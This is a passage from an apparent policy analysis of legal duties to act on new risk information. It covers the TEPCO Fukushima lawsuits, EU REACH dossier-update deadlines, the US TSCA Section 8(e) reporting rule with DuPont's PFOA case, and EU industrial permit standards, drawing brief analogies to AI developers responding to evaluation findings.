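In 2012, TEPCO shareholders sued former executives on the company's behalf. They had to prove fault, so their case depended on the question the Supreme Court had avoided. In July 2022, the Tokyo District Court ordered four of the executives to pay TEPCO ¥13.3 trillion, about $94 billion, and cleared a fifth.

The district court found that the assessment had "a considerable scientific reliability" because leading researchers had compiled it for the government. It considered the 15.7-metre calculation similarly reliable. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the court held that a nuclear operator had to prevent an accident even if the possibility was remote, and called putting off a decision "extremely irrational and unforgivable". Yamaguchi (2022), in *Japan court holds utility execs liable for Fukushima crisis*, reports that the judges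 thought the executives could have prevented the disaster by taking the available science more seriously.

The Tokyo High Court reversed the judgment on 6 June 2025. Presiding judge Toshikazu Kino accepted that TEPCO should have respected the assessment, Nuclear Engineering International reports. But according to MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster*, the court did not consider the long-term predictions "pressing data" that required immediate safety measures, and it found that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami. USALI's *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima* describes the disagreement as whether the assessment was a credible warning or one opinion among many. It cites critics who argue that the High Court excuses executives who know of a serious risk, as long as the danger isn't imminent. The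 shareholders said they would appeal, but the Supreme Court does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026.

In the only criminal trial over the accident, the Tokyo District Court acquitted three former executives in 2019, ruling that they could not have foreseen such a large tsunami. The High Court upheld the verdict in 2023. The Standard's *Tokyo court upholds not guilty verdict for ex Tepco execs over Fukushima disaster* noted that this conflicted with the shareholders' victory, which still stood at the time. The results were not strictly contradictory, since prosecutors must meet a higher standard of proof than shareholders. The Supreme Court finalized two of the three acquittals in March 2025, according to *Japan court rejects $92 bn damages verdict against Fukushima operator ex-bosses* (2025).

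### How reliable did the assessment have to be?

The executives had some good reasons to doubt the assessment. The committee had given its own forecast a low grade, and in 2006 a government disaster council left earthquakes off Fukushima out of its planning because they had not occurred there repeatedly. The regulator had told the industry that the engineers' method was adequate for evaluating tsunamis.

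But how reliable a warning must be depends on the harm it concerns, as the German judges held in the Kalkar case. Miura mentions an international safety objective of no more than about one case of severe core damage per 10,000 years of operating an existing reactor. One tsunami earthquake every 133 years comes to 75 in 10,000 years. If a quarter of them struck where they could flood the plant, there would be about 19 floods. If every flood destroyed a reactor, TEPCO would have had to be about 95% sure that the committee was wrong about Fukushima to meet the objective. If Kusano was right that the plant could often survive, and only one flood in four led to core damage, TEPCO would still have had to be about 79% sure.

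These numbers are rough, but grading a forecast "slightly low" is very different from being 79% confident that it is false. The High Court's standard would make more sense if the only possible response had been extremely expensive, but evidence too weak to justify closing a plant for years may be strong enough to justify new doors.

### More study, and what to do in the meantime

TEPCO had good reason to ask the engineering society where off Fukushima the fault might slip and by how much. The committee had specified neither, and anyone designing a sea wall needed to know both. If the wall had to wait for better data, the study was a proper part of a reassessment.

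Other features of the referral look more like postponement. The society's tsunami subcommittee included researchers from TEPCO and other power companies, and its existing method already left out the source in dispute. TEPCO set no condition under which it would act before the study ended. Above all, it kept using the lower figure. In 2009, when it already had the 15.7-metre result, it recalculated the design level with the old method and got at most 6.1 metres. An operator that really considers a question open should prepare for the worse answer until the question is settled, at least where preparing is cheap. Regulators can look for the same signs when an AI developer responds to one worrying evaluation by commissioning another, although developers can often repeat such tests within days.

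TEPCO could have taken several measures without knowing the exact height of the wave. Watertight doors and sealed openings around the emergency generators would have taken much less time than a sea wall and would have helped against water from any direction. Kanno doubted that anyone then considered them reliable against a tsunami, but TEPCO listed watertightening among its own measures of 2002. Miura found that the turbine buildings had almost no such protection in 2011, yet still kept out some of the water.

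The shareholders argued for an emergency power source on higher ground, according to AFP's *$92 bn damage order against ex-bosses of Fukushima operator overturned* (2025). The executives replied that the risks were unpredictable. That objection is weak, because a backup on higher ground doesn't depend on predicting the wave's height precisely.

According to TEPCO (2012), the regulator itself had warned the power companies during the review of existing plants that a tsunami above the calculated height could disable the low-lying seawater pumps and damage reactor cores. It asked them to consider specific measures at plants with little margin and to inform their top managers. The regulator did not mention flooded buildings, but it also didn't know about the 15.7-metre figure. TEPCO could have reported that figure in 2008 without spending anything on construction, and the regulator could then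 have decided whether the plant could safely wait for the study.

The most drastic option was a temporary shutdown, which Miura thought TEPCO and the regulator had to consider while the site remained exposed. A shutdown would have sharply reduced the electricity supply, and the fuel would still have needed cooling. But spent fuel gives off less heat over time, so the operators would have had longer to restore power. When the tsunami came, Unit 4 was shut down for inspection, with all its fuel in a storage pool. Nobody added water to the pool for more than eight days, yet the fuel apparently stayed covered.

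## Chemicals: fixed deadlines for acting on new information

A company can easily put off acting on new information when no rule sets a time limit, as TEPCO did for almost three years with its 15.7-metre tsunami estimate. EU chemicals law also set no specific time limit until the Commission added deadlines at the end of 2020.

Under REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). The registration dossier describes the substance's properties, hazards and uses, and how to handle it safely. Article 22 requires companies to update the dossier "without undue delay" after changes such as a new company name or new knowledge of the substance's risks. New knowledge triggers this duty if the company could reasonably be expected to have it and it leads to changes in the safety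 data sheet for users or in the chemical safety report, which contains the company's risk assessment.

### Files that nobody updated

ECHA's *A study to gather insights on the drivers, barriers, costs and benefits* (2017), which consultants wrote for the agency, reports that companies had never updated 64% of the registrations submitted since 2008. WKO's *Dossier update experiences* (2019) puts the share at 67% by February 2019. The rise may mean little, because companies had recently submitted new dossiers for the last registration deadline, in May 2018. Among dossiers more than four years old, 45% had never been updated.

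A file that has not been updated may still be current, so inspections provide better evidence. In 2019 national authorities checked 813 companies in 28 countries and found 166 substances whose registrations needed an update. The companies had made 125 of these updates in full and 11 in part, and had not made the other 30. ECHA's *REF-7 project report on registration duties* (2020) puts the failure rate at 18%, or 25% if partial updates count as failures.

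Even these figures may be too favourable for new science. The inspectors looked mainly at whether companies had registered their substances properly, and the only update duty on the project's list of legal provisions concerned changes in tonnage. A company can learn its own tonnage from its accounts, but it has to go looking for a new toxicology study. Yet fewer than half of the companies had a system for keeping even their tonnages or uses up to date. (The countries chose which companies to inspect, so the sample may not represent the whole market.)

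The consultants' survey helps explain the neglect. Of the companies that answered, 68% had no system for noticing new data. Many regarded registration as the end of the process, partly because companies selling the same substance usually register it jointly, and most pay the lead company a single fee for access to the data. The lead company often had no way to make the others contribute to later updates. Companies also complained that Article 22 was vague about what counted as new information and who had to act on it. Only 322 of the roughly 5,700 companies and other registrants contacted replied, and 74% of those who replied had updated a dossier before, so the typical company was probably less diligent than those in the survey.

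Companies also had little reason to fear being caught. The environmental group EEB (2019) cited the EU ombudsman's view that the main problem was a lack of incentives to update. From 2009 to 2024, ECHA checked only 23% of all dossiers for compliance (National Law Review, *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers*, 2025). According to the 2019 slides, most updates followed a request or a letter campaign from the agency.

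### A deadline for each kind of change

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/1435* (2020) took effect in December 2020. It keeps the words "without undue delay" but sets a maximum time for almost every trigger:

| What has changed | Time limit | When the time starts |
|---|---|---|
| The company's identity or status | 3 months | The change takes effect |
| The substance's composition | 3 months | The company starts making or importing the new version |
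| A higher tonnage band | 3 months | The company reaches the band, or receives the last test report if it needs certain new tests |
| A new use | 3 months | The company has all the information it needs to assess the risk |
| Knowledge of the risks | 6 months | The company knows, or should reasonably have known |
| The company's own hazard classification | 6 months | The company decides to change it |
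| A need for certain advanced tests, which ECHA must approve first | 6 months, or 12 for a group of substances | The company identifies the need |
| The chemical safety report or safe-use guidance | 12 months | The company identifies the need |

A company that misses a deadline has automatically caused undue delay, so an inspector no longer has to argue about what was reasonable. The deadlines are maximums, and companies must still act as quickly as they can. The new rules are also much easier to explain. *Brief Recommendations for Keeping REACH Dossiers Up to Date* (2025), from the European chemical industry association Cefic, lists common triggers and their deadlines in a five-row table.

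Under the rule on risks, the six months start when the company "may reasonably be expected to have become aware" of the new knowledge, even if nobody there has read the relevant study. By contrast, the "reasonable amount of time" in the EU Code of Practice starts only when the developer actually becomes aware. The Commission also treats information as new if a company should have learned of it since its last update, even if the information is much older. For example, if a company overlooked a 2015 study when it registered and somebody points it out in 2026, the study still counts as new.

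An update can take much longer than six months if the new knowledge requires more tests. For certain basic tests, a company has up to six months to identify the need, and then three more to open negotiations with a laboratory. Once it has the final results, it normally has three months to update the dossier, or 12 if it also has to revise its chemical safety report. The process can therefore lawfully take 21 months, plus the time needed to agree a contract and run the tests. This is still better than an open-ended referral like TEPCO's, because the company has to start arranging the tests by a set date.

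The Commission based the deadlines on what companies had managed in the past, not on how severe the harm could be. Companies have a general duty to act quickly, but the six-month limit is the same for evidence of skin irritation as for evidence of cancer. The regulation also doesn't specify which studies are good enough to change a risk assessment. A similar six-month limit would give the hypothetical AI developer a latest date for responding to the paper with the 25-point gain, but the developer could still argue that the paper was immaterial and that the six months had never started.

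The consultants had proposed a partial remedy for this in 2017. About every three years, companies would update their dossiers or confirm that they were still correct, and ECHA would give them a way to record that they had reviewed the data and found nothing to change. The Commission adopted fixed deadlines without the periodic confirmation. ECHA therefore can't tell from an unchanged dossier whether the company has considered a new study and rejected it or has never looked.

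### Did compliance improve?

ECHA received 45,189 dossier updates from 2021 to 2025, according to CIRS Group's *ECHA releases five year operation report on REACH and CLP regulations*. If the 15,500 registrations it had checked by 2024 were 23% of the total, there were about 67,000 dossiers, each updated about once every seven years on average. But some companies update often and others never do, and the total doesn't show how many updates were due, arrived on time or had to be requested by ECHA.

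The deadlines have not solved the problem, and the agency's own assessment is mixed. Its review of those five years still finds a lack of timely updates, according to SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026), although the Transition Pathways Platform's *Five years on* (2026) notes that the quality of dossiers has improved. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2019 inspections with the same questions, so it is unclear whether the failure rate has fallen from 18%.

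One of ECHA's early checks suggests that deadlines work best when the regulator can tell from its own records which companies must act. The check covered 148 dossiers for substances that companies could no longer use without authorisation, although nobody had applied for it. EcoMundo's *Registrations* explains that the companies had to declare whether they had stopped making the substance or were using it in an exempt way. ECHA could find these dossiers by comparing its own records, but it has no list of the toxicology studies that each company should have read. The AI Office likewise has no list of the papers on jailbreaks or elicitation that developers should have read.

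### Reporting before assessing: the American rule

American law requires companies to report a possible chemical risk to the regulator before anyone has finished assessing it. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 applies when a company obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. The company must inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately, unless it knows the agency already has the information.

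"Immediately" is hardly more precise than "without undue delay", so the EPA set a deadline in its guidance. A 1978 policy gave companies 15 working days, and since 2003 they have had 30 calendar days, with much faster reporting for emergencies such as a dangerous spill. The period starts when an employee who can appreciate the information's significance obtains it. Companies can't wait for conclusive proof, since the statute requires only that the evidence reasonably support the conclusion.

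Despite the short deadline, companies did not report everything. In 1991 the EPA offered to limit the penalties for companies that searched their old files for unreported information, and it received more than 10,000 studies and reports. Some of these may have been precautionary, but with so many, it seems likely that many companies had read the duty narrowly for years.

The best-known case concerns PFOA, a chemical that DuPont used to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. According to the complaint that the EPA brought in 2004, the company had obtained three important pieces of information long before:

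- In 1981 DuPont found PFOA in the blood of pregnant workers, and at least one of them had passed it to her fetus.
- By the mid-1980s it had detected the chemical in public water supplies near the plant.
- By 1991 it knew that the level in local water was above its own guideline for exposure of residents.

The EPA received this information in 2001 from a lawyer for people living near the plant. By then, the blood result had gone unreported for about 20 years, though the policy originally allowed 15 working days to report it.

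DuPont settled in December 2005 without admitting liability. It agreed to pay a civil penalty of $10.25 million and to spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. The EPA called the penalty the largest it had obtained in an administrative case under any federal environmental law. But the $16.5 million total was less than 0.1% of DuPont's sales that year. The statute allowed up to $25,000 for each day of a violation, so failing to report a single finding for 20 years could in theory have cost more than $180 million, though a court might well not have counted every day.

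DuPont said it had interpreted the reporting rules differently from the agency. Its argument had some merit for the blood result, because a chemical can cross the placenta without doing harm. But 3M, which supplied the PFOA, had recently told DuPont about a study that seemed to show birth defects in rats, which made evidence of exposure before birth much more worrying. The water results are harder to excuse, since DuPont had chosen the guideline itself. The settlement did not resolve the legal question.

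Section 8(e) would also do little about the public research that AI developers are most likely to overlook. The EPA's guidance exempts results the agency can find itself, such as those in indexed scientific journals. The rule is designed for information that only the company has. An AI version would therefore cover an embedded evaluator's unpublished finding, even if the developer redacted it from the public report, but it would not make a developer respond to a university's paper. For private findings, Section 8(e) has a clear advantage over REACH, because the regulator sees the evidence within a month and can judge it while the company is still deciding what it means.

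### Permits that follow a published standard

In the EU, regulators decide when new knowledge has changed the standard for large factories, power stations and intensive pig and poultry farms. The Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010 requires permits to reflect the "best available techniques". "Best" means most effective in protecting the environment as a whole. A technique is "available" once companies have developed it far enough for use across the sector under economically and technically viable conditions.

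Plant operators can rely on the Commission to identify which techniques qualify. It collects data from governments, industry and environmental groups, then publishes formal conclusions for each sector, including the range of emissions that plants using the techniques can achieve. The authority that issues a plant's permit must normally set limits within that range. Within four years of the Commission publishing new conclusions on a plant's main activity, the authority must reconsider the permit, update it if necessary and make sure that the plant complies.

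This system also replaced a vaguer one, under which authorities only had to take the EU's reference documents into account and permits for similar plants differed widely. Authorities can still grant weaker limits if a plant's location or technical characteristics would make compliance disproportionately expensive, but they must give their reasons.

A company in this system knows exactly when the standard has changed because the date is published in the EU's Official Journal. It can plan its investment and, without breaking this rule, ignore any promising paper that appears before the next change. The disadvantage for the public is delay. The Commission began revising its standard for large combustion plants in 2011 and adopted the conclusions in 2017, which gave existing plants until 2021 to comply. The directive's preamble sets a goal of reviewing each sector's standard every eight years.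 If a technique just misses one review, it could therefore be eight years until the next and another four before the technique reaches every plant.

That may be tolerable for a power station, which runs for decades and can be very expensive to rebuild, but no frontier model stays on the market for anywhere near 12 years. An AI regulator could shorten the cycle, for instance by publishing approved evaluation methods every year and giving developers three months to apply them. Even then, a method that just missed the list would take up to 15 months to become compulsory. New York's proposed minimum standards would have a similar lag. Publishing a list also means that much of the argument happens during drafting, when the companies that must comply usually have the most data and staff to contribute.

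The directive makes an exception to its timetable when a plant's pollution is serious enough or operational safety requires other techniques. The authority must then reconsider the permit without waiting for new conclusions. An AI regulator that relied on a yearly list would need a similar exception for findings such as a universal jailbreak that takes few resources to use, and would have to decide how serious a finding must be to qualify.
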